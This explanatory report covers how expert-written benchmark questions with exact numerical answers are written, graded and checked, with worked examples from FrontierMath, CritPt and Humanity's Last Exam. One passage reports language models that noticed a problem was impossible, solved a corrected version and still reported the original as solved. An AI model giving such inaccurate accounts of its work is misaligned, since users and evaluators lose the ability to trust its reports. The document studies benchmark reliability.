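# Expert-written benchmark questions with exact numerical answers: how they are built, checked and graded

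## What these questions are and how a model is tested on them

An expert-written question with an exact numerical answer is a problem in mathematics or a quantitative science that a specialist writes so that only one number, or one precise mathematical expression, is correct. Researchers collect these problems into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing AI models, most of them large language models (programs that produce text). A computer can mark an answer by checking whether it matches the correct number, so nobody has to read the model's working.

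Several of the hardest AI tests published since 2024 use questions of this kind, and scores on them have risen fast. When the research group Epoch AI announced its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that none of six leading models solved more than 2% of the problems. In 2026, OpenAI reported in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* that its own model scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier. These scores measure a model's ability only if each question has exactly one answer, the stored answer is right, and the marking program recognises correct responses.

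### The parts of a test item

A test item has four parts: the question text given to the model, a stored reference answer against which responses are marked, the answer type (such as an integer, a decimal or a formula), and the grading rule that determines when a response counts as correct. For example, the question "How many prime numbers are there below 1,000?" has the reference answer 168, and its answer type is integer. The natural grading rule is exact equality, so only 168 earns the point.

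Grading rules for formulas need more thought. CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, includes a quantum computing task in which two operations each go wrong with probability p, and an error is equally likely to be any of 15 kinds. Three of the 15 leave the quantum state unharmed. The task is to find the state's fidelity (how closely it matches the intended one) as a function of p, and the reference answer is (1 − 12p/15)². A response of (1 − 4p/5)² is the same function written differently. A program that compared the two character by character would mark the response wrong, so the grading rule has to check whether they are algebraically equivalent.

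Benchmark makers usually keep more than the question and answer for each item. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report that contributors to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark across many academic subjects, also had to submit the question's subject, their name and institution, and a detailed rationale for the solution. The rationale isn't used to score responses, but it matters later if someone suspects that the reference answer is wrong.

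### One run, from prompt to score

Epoch AI publishes the full prompt for FrontierMath in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Software adds the question text and the answer type to a standard set of instructions and sends them to the model. The model can reason at length and run Python code. Each piece of code can run for up to 30 seconds and starts from a blank state, so the model has to redefine anything it computed earlier. The whole run is limited to one million tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write). At 660,000 tokens, the software forces the model to submit an answer in its next message. A run that reaches the one-million-token limit without a submitted answer scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

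The model submits a Python function called "answer" that takes no input and returns an object of the declared type. For the prime-counting question, it would return 168. The function may compute its result, again within 30 seconds, so a model can submit an integer with thousands of digits without writing them out. A verification script then checks whether the answer matches the known solution exactly or otherwise agrees with it. The model gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no partial credit for a good approach that ends in a small mistake. The benchmark score is the share of questions answered correctly.

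Benchmarks differ in answer extraction, the step that isolates the final answer from the full response. This step is nearly trivial for FrontierMath because the model fills in a slot, but CritPt requires a second round. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) first let the model write out its solution freely, then ask it to copy the result into a code template, because they found that early conversion into code can distort the intermediate steps. A rule-based grader, a program that compares answers by fixed rules, runs the extracted code and checks the result. If the answer has several components, all of them must match.

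Models answer Humanity's Last Exam questions in ordinary prose that ends in a final answer. For the published results, a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, judges whether each response agrees with the reference answer. This model judge can easily match a fraction to a decimal in the reference answer, but it can also make mistakes.

A score of zero on a question can therefore have different causes, which can't be distinguished from the score alone. It is a model error if the question is well-posed (its text fixes exactly one correct answer), the reference answer is correct and the model's answer is wrong. It is a benchmark error if the question or its reference answer is defective. It is a grader error if both are sound but the model's answer was marked incorrectly.

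### Why test makers ask for a number

Benchmarks use exact numerical answers mainly because marking by hand is expensive. Besiroglu and colleagues chose mathematics partly because its problems can be "rigorously and automatically verified", whereas many other fields need subjective judgment or expensive tests. The saving grows with every model and every repetition. Zhu and colleagues tested 12 model configurations five times each on 70 physics challenges, which makes 4,200 responses, not counting the smaller tasks. Marking physics by hand takes an expert who can follow every step and recognise a valid alternative route, and few groups could pay for that 4,200 times.

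Multiple-choice answers are even easier to grade, since the grader only has to read a letter, but they are also easier to guess. The multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam have five or more options, so a blind guess has at most a 20% chance of being right. FrontierMath's reviewers aim for less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics. The options also give the model candidates to test or eliminate. Models scored higher on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam than on the exact-answer part, though some of that gap may come from differences in subject and difficulty between the two sets. Asking for a number does not always prevent guessing. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports, which has few plausible answers.

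Written proofs, at the other extreme, show how the model reached its conclusion. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* that short-answer tests miss this, since a model can reach a correct final answer through flawed reasoning, and guessing the answer is often much easier than deriving it. They built benchmarks of both kinds at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Human experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7 points.

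| Model (2025) | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |

The drop from the first column to the last is partly due to the problems themselves, which differ between columns and are harder by design in the advanced proofs, so not all of it reflects answers the models could not justify. Still, Grok 4 beat GPT-5 by more than seven points on short answers and lost to it on both sets of proofs, so a ranking by final answers does not carry over to proofs. Luong and colleagues also built an automatic proof marker, but they judged it an imperfect substitute for human experts and used the experts' marks for their main results.

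A machine-checked proof avoids some of this trade-off. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom present 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Nobody knew the answers, so there are no reference answers that could be wrong. But someone must first translate each conjecture into Lean correctly, and the test is extremely hard. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem.

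### From school contests to model benchmarks

The format is much older than language models. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, every answer is an integer from 000 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. A contestant can work on a problem for many minutes, but a machine can mark the three-digit answer.

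Two collections from 2021, GSM8K and MATH, made short final answers a standard way to test language models. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and MATH of problems from mathematics competitions. By November 2024, the best models scored above 90% on each, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. A year later, Luong and colleagues listed the AIME, which testers had also adopted as a benchmark, among the tests approaching saturation. A saturated test no longer separates strong models from one another. Test makers kept the short answer, which had worked well, but needed harder questions, so they recruited specialists or reworked the hardest contest problems.

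### Four recurring benchmarks

FrontierMath began as a collaboration with more than 60 mathematicians. Version 2 was released in June 2026, after a review found errors in 42% of problems. It has 295 questions in Tiers 1–3 and 43 research-level questions in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones for an advanced graduate student. Answers are often integers, but can also be objects such as matrices or symbolic expressions. Twelve questions are public. The rest are hidden from the public and from developers other than OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and has access to part of it. In a conflict-of-interest statement that now accompanies the 2024 announcement by Besiroglu and colleagues, Epoch AI says that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions and has access to their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI withheld for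 separate testing.

Humanity's Last Exam is the broadest of the four. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote its 2,500 public questions, of which 41% are mathematics and 9% physics. The organisers also keep a private set to detect models that have adapted to the public one. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice. The others require an exact short answer, often a number but sometimes a word or phrase, so only part of the benchmark falls within the scope of this report. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI reported scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o and 25.3% for GPT-5, and listed GPT-5 separately because it was released after the questions were published.

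CritPt (Complex Research using Integrated Thinking – Physics Test) has 71 challenges written by over 50 physicists. Each challenge is about the size of a warm-up project for a junior graduate student. The physicists also broke the challenges down into 190 smaller tasks, including the quantum one above. An answer can be a number, a symbolic expression or a Python function that the grader runs on test cases. One challenge is public with its solution. Solutions to the other 70 stay on a grading server, which accepts only complete sets of 70 answers and at most ten submissions per account per day, to prevent people from finding answers by trial and error. GPT-5 without tools scored 5.7% in 2025. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on the original questions, 35.7%, in *CritPt Benchmark*, a running comparison by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. A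 revised version, CritPt v2, also exists.

IMO-AnswerBench, the short-answer set used for the first column of the table, has 400 problems, 100 each in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Contest setters wrote the original problems for past Olympiads. Experts then changed the wording, the numbers or the whole formulation, in some cases with the help of language models, to keep models from reciting a remembered solution. A panel of IMO medallists and mathematicians vetted the revised problems. The answers are short but not always single numbers. One, for example, is the set of all real numbers except −4. Luong and colleagues released the benchmark publicly. A model judge built on Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts the answers and compares them with the reference answers.

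### Scoring repeated attempts

A language model can give different answers to the same question on different tries, because it chooses its words partly at random. Testers therefore often ask each question several times, and there are two common ways of turning k attempts into one score. Mean@k is the average accuracy over all k attempts. Pass@k is the share of questions solved in at least one of the k attempts. Suppose two models each try three questions four times:

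| | Question A | Question B | Question C | mean@4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 4 right | 1 right | 0 right | 42% | 67% |
| Model Y | 2 right | 2 right | 1 right | 42% | 100% |

Both models got 5 of 12 attempts right, so they have the same mean@4. Y scores far higher on pass@4, even though X is dependable on question A and Y is not dependable on any question. Pass@4 is more useful if someone can recognise the right answer among the four attempts; otherwise, mean@4 is.

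Pass@k also increases the chance of succeeding by guessing. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. With four random guesses at a five-option question, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. It falls to about 0.4% if the answer is equally likely to be any integer from 000 to 999.

Published scores use different measures, and sources name them inconsistently. CritPt's 5.7% for GPT-5 is a mean@5 and corresponds to 20 correct responses out of 350. Most IMO-AnswerBench scores are mean@8, but the 80.0% for Gemini Deep Think comes from a single run. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* uses "pass@1" for an average over repeated attempts, which this report calls mean@k. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported that 57% of FrontierMath problems had been solved at least once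 by October 2025. This is a pass@k type of figure, so it measures how much of the benchmark models could solve with repeated attempts, not the success rate a user could expect from one try.

Some testers also report reliability. Zhu and colleagues add a stricter "consistently solved rate", on which GPT-5 with code and web search scored 10.0%, or seven of 70 challenges, compared with 12.6% on the less strict measure. Repeated attempts can also show which questions are no longer informative. When CritPt v2 came out, seven leading models solved 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts, and Artificial Analysis now bases the CritPt part of its overall index on the other 40.

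## Writing a question that has one number as its answer

Few research results are numbers. Mathematicians mostly prove general statements and physicists often develop methods, so the writer of a benchmark question has to find a number that depends on such a result. Writers usually choose a particular case and ask for a count, a coefficient or a decimal value that a solver is unlikely to get right without understanding the general result. They also have to state every convention that affects the number and pick a quantity that is hard to guess.

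### From a research result to a number

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes several problems from ExpertMath, a set of research-level questions by university mathematicians. One asks for the trace of a symmetry (the sum of the diagonal entries of its matrix) acting on certain polynomial functions. A known product formula gives the trace for every choice of two whole-number parameters, n and m. The problem's author asked only about n = 3 and m = 2, where the answer is 35.

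Another ExpertMath problem turns a structural fact into a count. It concerns the asymptotic Hecke algebra, a number system that mathematicians build from a group of reflections, with one basis element for each member of the group. Some members are known as distinguished involutions, and their basis elements add up to the identity, which plays the role of 1. A computer can't compare that fact with a stored number, so the author chose one reflection group, D₈, and asked solvers to square the sum and add up the coefficients of the result. Squaring the identity changes nothing and every coefficient is 1, so the total is the number of distinguished involutions, 11,504. One language model followed the argument this far, then confused that number with the number of irreducible representations (the group's basic building blocks) and answered 170, so checking the final number exposed a mistake in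 the last conceptual step.

*Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with contributors to its benchmark of newly written mathematics problems. For the harder part, some contributors submitted questions they had recently been thinking about, whose key step combines standard facts in a way that a professional could work out but nobody has published as a theorem. Others started from specialised papers. One contributor recalled that in a 2025 project a single paper was sometimes enough for a hard question. As models got better at searching the literature, writers increasingly had to combine ideas from several papers. A hard problem often took a day or more to write.

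The physicists behind CritPt worked to explicit criteria. Zhu and colleagues required each problem to be search-proof, meaning that nobody can look up the final answer, although solving the problem takes only public knowledge. The answer also had to be guess-resistant. It usually contains at least one non-universal quantity, which is a quantity that depends on the details of the particular system. Most of the problems are of three kinds, or mixtures of them:

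- a modified version of a published result, like a follow-up project to an existing paper
- a known method applied to a specific system where the application takes real work
- an intermediate step of a calculation that a paper leaves out

Creating one full challenge took more than 40 hours of expert effort on average. To test whether searching would help, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 web access in addition to its coding tools, and its average score rose from 10.6% to 12.6%. They took the small gain as confirmation that the problems are search-proof, but the evidence is weak because a model that can't carry out the rest of a calculation will fail even after it finds a useful paper.

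### Conventions that change the answer

A small counting problem shows how a question can have three answers, depending on which strings count as the same. How many binary strings (rows of zeros and ones) of length 12, arranged in a circle, have no two adjacent ones? If the 12 positions are numbered, so that rotating a string usually gives a different one, the answer is 322. If strings that differ only by a rotation count as the same, the answer is 31. If mirror images also count as the same, it is 26, because the 31 include five pairs of mirror images that no rotation can match.

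Both of the smaller counts appear in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public reference work. The entry *Number of binary necklaces of length n with no subsequence 00* includes 31, and *Number of n-bead two-color bracelets with 00 prohibited* includes 26. Both entries forbid adjacent zeros instead of adjacent ones, but the counts are the same because swapping the two digits turns one problem into the other.

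Each of the three answers is correct under some reading of the question. A solver who gives 26 when the reference answer is 31 hasn't made a mathematical mistake, but still scores zero. One more sentence makes the question well-posed, with 31 as its only answer: "Two arrangements count as the same exactly when a rotation turns one into the other."

Conventions take up far more room in research-level physics questions. CritPt's public challenge is about a circuit that prepares an encoded quantum state and uses an extra qubit to detect errors. Before posing the question, CritPt numbers the qubits, lists the operators that define the code, and specifies how often each gate fails and which errors can follow. It also states that the operations in the printed formula run from right to left. A solver who read them from left to right would analyse a different circuit.

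Another CritPt problem, challenge 44, was published with a convention missing. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a physicist found the gap during an expert audit. The challenge concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which quantum spins sit at the corners of a honeycomb pattern and each interacts with its three neighbours. The original text set the strength J of all interactions to 1 and described a small lattice. Solvers had to give the number of lowest-energy states, the number of these that belong to a class called the flux-free sector, and their energy to three decimal places.

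The text did not say what J multiplies. Some physicists write the interaction with Pauli matrices, σ, and others with spin operators, S, which are half as large: S = σ/2. Each interaction is a product of two such operators, one for each neighbour, so the two versions are related by

S × S = (σ/2) × (σ/2) = (σ × σ)/4.

Every energy in the model therefore differs by a factor of four between the two conventions. The number of lowest-energy states stays the same, since rescaling all energies doesn't change which states are lowest. A solver could get both counts right and still lose the point, because CritPt requires every part of an answer to match. Asking for three decimals specified the precision of the energy but not its scale. The expert fixed the question by writing out the model's full energy formula, including its sign, and stating that σ stands for the standard Pauli matrices.

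Sometimes a question leaves out a number needed to solve it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and dropped one about metal fatigue that didn't give the maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it is marked wrong even if its reasoning is sound.

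A complete question can also fail to match what its writer intended. One of the machine-generated questions that Son, Yang and colleagues print asks for the number of paths from (0, 0) to (15, 12) in unit steps right or up. After the start, a path may not touch or rise above the line y = 4x/5. But the end point is on that line, since 4/5 of 15 is 12, so every path touches it and the literal answer is 0. If the end point is exempt, the answer is 610,270. The second reading is probably the intended one, but a solver has to guess that.

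Some benchmarks require every question to have a unique answer. *Riemann-Bench* (2026), for example, requires each of its 25 research-level problems to have a unique solution in closed form, meaning an explicit expression. Such a rule only helps if the writer notices when a question can be read in more than one way, and specialists easily overlook a convention that everyone in their field shares.

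Writers can't rely on models to point out that a question is ill-posed. Son, Kim and colleagues tested 11 models on 99 submissions they had rejected as ill-posed because of contradictions, missing assumptions or the lack of a unique answer. A response counted as correct only if it identified the flaw. The best model, GLM-5, did this in 49% of attempts and GPT-5 in 43%. More recent models seem to notice flaws more often, but they don't always act on them. Yang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave models mechanics problems with an impossible value or assumption. Three recent models failed to reject the flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of these 12, the model stated the flaw and solved a corrected version, but still reported the original problem as solved.

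That behaviour can be reasonable in conversation, where the user can read the explanation. In a test with exact numerical answers, the grader sees only the number. The model gets credit if its correction happens to match the writer's unstated assumption. Otherwise, the failure looks like any other wrong answer.

### Making the answer hard to guess

The string question is now well-posed, but 31 is a poor answer for a test. It is a small number, and a short program can find it by listing all 4,096 strings. Raising the length to 60 removes both weaknesses. There are about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ strings of that length, too many to list, and the answers become large:

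| Arrangements that count as the same | Length 12 | Length 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None (numbered positions) | 322 | 3,461,452,808,002 |
| Rotations | 31 | 57,690,911,721 |
| Rotations and turning over | 26 | 28,846,545,015 |

Requiring a large exact answer also helps a grader detect a faulty shortcut. A string of length 60 usually has 60 different rotations, so a solver might divide the first count by 60. This gives about 57,690,880,133, which shares its first five digits with the correct answer but is wrong, because strings with a repeating pattern have fewer than 60 different rotations. A grader that requires exact equality would reject this answer, but one that allows an error of one part in a million would accept it.

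A solver could still find the answer to the longer version by searching. OEIS lists the rotation counts up to length 47 and gives a formula for any length. To meet CritPt's standard, the writer would have to change the rule until no published formula covered it.

Some deep questions have easily guessed answers. In one Soohak problem, solvers must find the smallest number of copies of a standard four-dimensional piece that, when joined together, smoothly contain a particular curved three-dimensional space. The contributor thought the exact value would be hard to infer by combining published results. But the answer is a whole number that can be as low as 0, so a solver who doesn't know the geometry could try 0, 1 and 2.

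Memorable values are a particular problem in physics, where, as Zhu and colleagues point out, elegant results often come out as 0, 1/2 or π regardless of the system or method. One reason is that many physical quantities are universal. Topological numbers, for instance, can be identical in materials whose atoms are arranged and interact quite differently. A model that recognises the type of material can give the usual value without calculating anything, and a model that calculates badly may still arrive at it. A non-universal quantity, such as the energy of one particular small lattice, has no usual value to recall. This is why CritPt answers tend to be decimals with several digits, large integers or long expressions.

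The answer to CritPt's public challenge is a formula for the fidelity of the final state as a function of p, the error rate of each gate. The formula contains a fraction with powers of p up to p⁵ in its numerator and denominator. When p is small, the fidelity is about 1 − (16/25)p². A physicist might guess the p² without any calculation, because the setup describes a fault-tolerant circuit, in which a single gate failure should not spoil the result undetected. The factor 16/25 and the remaining terms can't be guessed because they depend on the details of this circuit.

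One way to make a yes-or-no question harder to guess is to ask several related ones and give credit only when all the answers are right. Random guesses on ten such questions would all be right once in 1,024 tries, on average. CritPt uses this method in the rare cases where a yes-or-no question is essential.

How much guessing is acceptable in a benchmark depends on its size and on the models' scores. FrontierMath allows up to a 1% chance of guessing each answer, ten times the AIME's one in a thousand. With 300 questions at that limit, a model that only guessed would get 300 × 0.01 = 3 right on average, or one percentage point, and would have a 95% chance of getting at least one right. Three is an upper bound on the average, since most FrontierMath answers are presumably much harder to guess than the limit requires. One percentage point gained by luck would matter when the best models score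 below 2%, as they did in 2024, but hardly at all once they solve most of the problems.

Under pass@k, a question counts as solved if any of k attempts is correct, so more attempts make a lucky success more likely. If each guess has a 1% chance of being correct, the chance of at least one correct guess in eight independent attempts is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. The table shows how many of 300 questions a guessing model would solve at least once, on average.

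| Chance per guess | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 12 | 23 | 142 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 19 |

Under mean@k, the expected score from guessing stays at 1% or 0.1% however many attempts the model gets. The figures in the table are for independent attempts, but a language model's attempts are rarely independent. Repeated attempts don't help a model that answers 1/2 every time, but a model that tries ten different plausible values will find the right one if it is among them.

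### Right answers from wrong or missing reasoning

A correct answer doesn't prove that the solver had a valid argument, even when nobody could have guessed the number blindly. For the string question at length 60, for example, a solver can count the arrangements for lengths 2 to 12 by computer, which gives 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 15, 19 and 31, and look up this sequence in OEIS. Putting n = 60 into the formula there gives all 11 digits correctly, and the solver doesn't need to prove the formula or know why it works.

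In a blog post on FrontierMath, Evan Chen (2024), who helps to mark proofs at the IMO, writes that contest problems for humans should require a creative idea, take little work to carry out after that, and avoid specialised knowledge. FrontierMath keeps the first requirement and reverses the other two, since an AI system can run code and has vast reference material. IMO problems with numerical answers tend to have answers that are easy to guess but hard to prove, so the marks have to depend on the proof. In FrontierMath, as in programming contests, the solver implements an algorithm instead of writing a proof. Chen thinks this format can support "genuinely serious problems" because finding an algorithm that produces the right number can take a lot of insight.

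The main question is how often a solver can find the right algorithm without understanding why it is right. Chen concedes that code is not a perfect replacement for a proof. He adds that the organisers were "pretty ruthless" in rejecting problems they thought a solver could answer by "engineer's induction", which means trusting a pattern because it holds in the first few cases. This screening depends on reviewers spotting the pattern, and a model that can run thousands of small cases may find patterns they missed.

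Another reply is that a mistaken solution is unlikely to reach the right answer when the chain of reasoning is long. Bartosz Naskręcki, who wrote one of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems, reports on 11 attempts by an AI system to solve it. The answer is an exact large integer reached after seven conceptual steps, and an error in any step will almost certainly make the integer wrong. Only one attempt produced the right integer, although most of the required ideas appeared somewhere in the 11 attempts.

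Experts also leave gaps in their solutions. In an ExpertMath problem with a parameter r, the task is to count the different irreducible representations that make up a larger representation. The author's solution gives r + 1 as the count, but what it calculates is the sum of the squares of the number of times each irreducible representation occurs. One that occurred twice would add 4 to this sum but only 1 to the count. The answer is still right because none occurs more than once here, but the solution doesn't explain this. A model that skipped the same step would get full credit.

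How often this happens in practice is only partly known. For ExpertMath, reviewers checked the model solutions twice, first against the reference answer and then by reading the derivation. Son, Yang and colleagues don't report how many solutions passed the first check and failed the second, which could have measured the rate directly. We also can't infer the natural rate from the final data, because they selected four correct and five incorrect model solutions for each problem.

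In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured how often models answer contest mathematics problems correctly without a valid proof. They asked models for full solutions to problems with final answers, kept the solutions whose answers were correct, and had former Olympiad contestants judge the proofs. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. Across the whole corpus, two judges reading the same proof disagreed about 10% of the time, so Gemini's loss is not much larger than the noise in the judging, but o3's is much too large to explain that way. Two models with similar final-answer scores can therefore differ considerably in how often they can justify their answers.

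These judges could fail a proof for a missing step, but Yeadon and colleagues counted a solution as flawed only if it contained a false statement. They studied 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 exact-answer physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24, or 16%, contained an error in the reasoning. The figure is uncertain because it is hard to agree on errors in a long derivation. Physicists and language models reviewed solutions separately, and they agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79% of the cases that both covered. The lead author had to make the final decision on 16 of the 24.

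Automatic checks would make larger studies cheaper, but they miss many errors. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, uses a program to search for slips in the derivations behind correct answers. An expert confirmed 171 of 189 slips that it flagged. In a separate comparison, the automatic checks found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts marked in correct answers, so a count based on these checks would be too low.

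Of the 237 solutions in the physics data, 107 contained a false step. Marking by the final answer alone would have rejected 83 of those 107 (78%) and given full credit to the other 24.

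## Deriving the reference answer and checking it with code

Most question writers derive the answer on paper and then compare it with a computer calculation. Mistakes still get through. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones across the benchmark's tiers. The string question from the previous section is small enough to show how such mistakes happen.

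### The string question worked in full

The question asks how many ways there are to arrange 12 digits, each 0 or 1, in a circle with no two 1s adjacent, if rotations count as the same arrangement.

Counting is easier if we first ignore rotations and treat the positions in each string as numbered. For length n, the count is then the Lucas number L(n). The Lucas numbers start with L(1) = 1 and L(2) = 3, and each later one is the sum of the previous two, which gives 4, 7, 11, 18 and so on, up to L(12) = 322. Abrazolica's blog post *Counting Restricted Necklaces* derives this rule from a two-by-two matrix that records which digits may follow which.

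Dividing 322 by 12 doesn't give a whole number, because some strings have fewer than 12 different rotations. The string 010101010101, for example, has only two. Burnside's lemma, a standard theorem about counting under symmetry, handles these cases. Each of the 12 rotations (including the one that moves nothing) leaves some number of strings unchanged, and the average of these 12 numbers is the number of different arrangements.

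Take the rotation by three places. It leaves a string unchanged only if the string consists of the same three-digit block four times. The block must itself be valid when closed into a circle, so there are L(3) = 4 such strings. The rotation by nine places leaves the same four strings unchanged. Grouping all the rotations in this way gives the formula

(1/n) × Σ φ(d) L(n/d), with the sum running over the divisors d of n.

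Here d is the number of times the block repeats. Euler's function φ(d) counts the whole numbers from 1 to d that have no common factor with d, which is also the number of rotations in that group. For n = 12, the terms are:

| Repeats d | Rotations φ(d) | Block length 12/d | Unchanged strings L(12/d) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 322 | 322 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 14 |
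| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The products add up to 372, and 372/12 = 31. A short Python program confirms the result without using the formula:

```python
n = 12
found = set()
for i in range(2**n):
    s = format(i, f"0{n}b")
    if "11" not in s + s[0]:
        found.add(min(s[k:] + s[:k] for k in range(n)))
print(len(found))
```

The program checks all 4,096 strings. It adds a copy of the first digit to the end of each string so that it also detects ones in both the first and last positions. It keeps only the numerically smallest rotation of each valid string, so that all rotations of a string count as one, and prints the total, 31.

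For n = 60, the formula has 12 terms. The largest is L(60) = 3,461,452,808,002, and the other 11 add 1,895,258. Dividing the total, 3,461,454,703,260, by 60 gives 57,690,911,721. The program can't confirm this number because going through 2⁶⁰ strings at a billion per second would take more than 36 years. Support for the n = 60 answer has to come from the formula's success on short strings and from other checks.

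L(1) is 1, because in a circle of length 1 the position is its own neighbour and so cannot hold a one. The easiest mistake is to set L(1) to 2 by treating the position as part of a row, where it could hold a zero or a one. The term also matters for longer strings, because it counts those that every rotation leaves unchanged. Only the strings of all zeros and all ones have this property, and the string of all ones breaks the rule.

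With L(1) = 2, the sum for n = 12 becomes 376, which is not divisible by 12. Since a count must be a whole number, the writer knows that something is wrong. The same check catches this error at every length above 1, because the correct sum is divisible by n and the error adds φ(n), which is smaller than n.

This check only helps if the writer looks at the remainder. Many programs divide whole numbers with an operator that discards it, so 376 divided by 12 comes out as 31, which happens to be the correct answer despite the slip. A slip in the other direction, L(1) = 0, would give 368/12, and the program would print 30, which is wrong.

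Looking the number up in the literature carries a similar risk. According to the OEIS entry for the rotation counts, *A000358*, one published paper cites this sequence when its authors mean another, in which every term is smaller by one. A reader who followed the paper's intended definition would get 30 for length 12, because that definition excludes the arrangement with no ones.

### Six checks and their blind spots

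Integrality is a cheap test, but it only applies to counts. Writers in mathematics and physics have several more general checks:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force on small cases | A wrong formula or starting value | Errors that appear only at larger sizes |
| A second derivation | Slips in algebra or arithmetic | A wrong assumption behind both derivations |
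| Evaluation at two precisions | Rounding errors | A wrong formula, evaluated accurately |
| Limiting cases and symmetry | Missing or misplaced terms | Errors that vanish in the chosen limit |
| Computer algebra | Wrong integrals, lost factors | Steps the software can't express, and its own faults |
| Simulation with an error estimate | Large errors | Small errors and rare events |

For the string question, the writer can run the brute-force program for every length from 1 to 20 and compare the results with the formula. Length 1 belongs in the test because it exposes the mistake in L(1). But a program that evaluates the formula with 32-bit whole numbers, which go up to 2,147,483,647, would pass this test and still fail at length 60. Its results would be correct through length 44 and could go wrong from length 45, where the Lucas number is 2,537,720,636.

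A second derivation sorts the arrangements by their number of 1s. Each 1 must be followed by a 0, so the pair can be treated as a single block. An arrangement of length 12 with three 1s has three blocks and six single 0s, and these nine pieces can be placed in a circle in ten ways. For zero to six 1s, the counts are 1, 1, 5, 10, 10, 3 and 1, which again add to 31. OEIS gives the general formula. This derivation doesn't use the Lucas numbers, so a mistake in L(1) can't affect it. But it treats rotations the same way as the first derivation, so a mistake about which arrangements count as the same would affect both.

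When an answer comes out as a decimal, the writer calculates it at two precisions, say 40 and then 80 digits, and trusts only the digits that stay the same. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, and subtracting two nearly equal numbers can destroy most of them without warning. An extreme example is g¹²⁰, where g = (1 + √5)/2 is the golden ratio. This number is irrational but differs from the Lucas number L(120) by less than 10⁻²⁵, so it looks like a whole number at 40 digits, and only the 80-digit calculation shows that it isn't one.

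Physicists often check answers in limiting cases because many formulas become simple at the edge of their range. In the CritPt task about two operations that each go wrong with probability p, the correct fidelity is (1 − 12p/15)². Someone who forgot that three of the 15 errors are harmless would write (1 − p)². Both formulas give 1 when p = 0, so that limit doesn't reveal the mistake. At p = 1 both operations go wrong, and the state survives only if both errors are harmless, with probability 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25. The correct formula gives this value, but the wrong one gives 0.

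Computer algebra systems manipulate formulas instead of numbers. In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well one of them, the Python library SymPy, can check derivations. A language model split each solution to an advanced physics problem into about eight steps and wrote a SymPy script for 83% of them. In a cosmology problem, this exposed an integral that was wrong by a factor of σ, the spread of the distribution. SymPy could only partly check approximations and limits, and couldn't check general tensor calculations in relativity or path integrals in quantum field theory.

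Choosing among 50 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the checker picked a correct solution for six of the 11 hardest problems, compared with four for a majority vote. But a solution can pass at every step and still be wrong. In 31% of the problems, solutions with different final answers tied for the highest score, so Gao and colleagues had a model compare them in pairs to break the tie.

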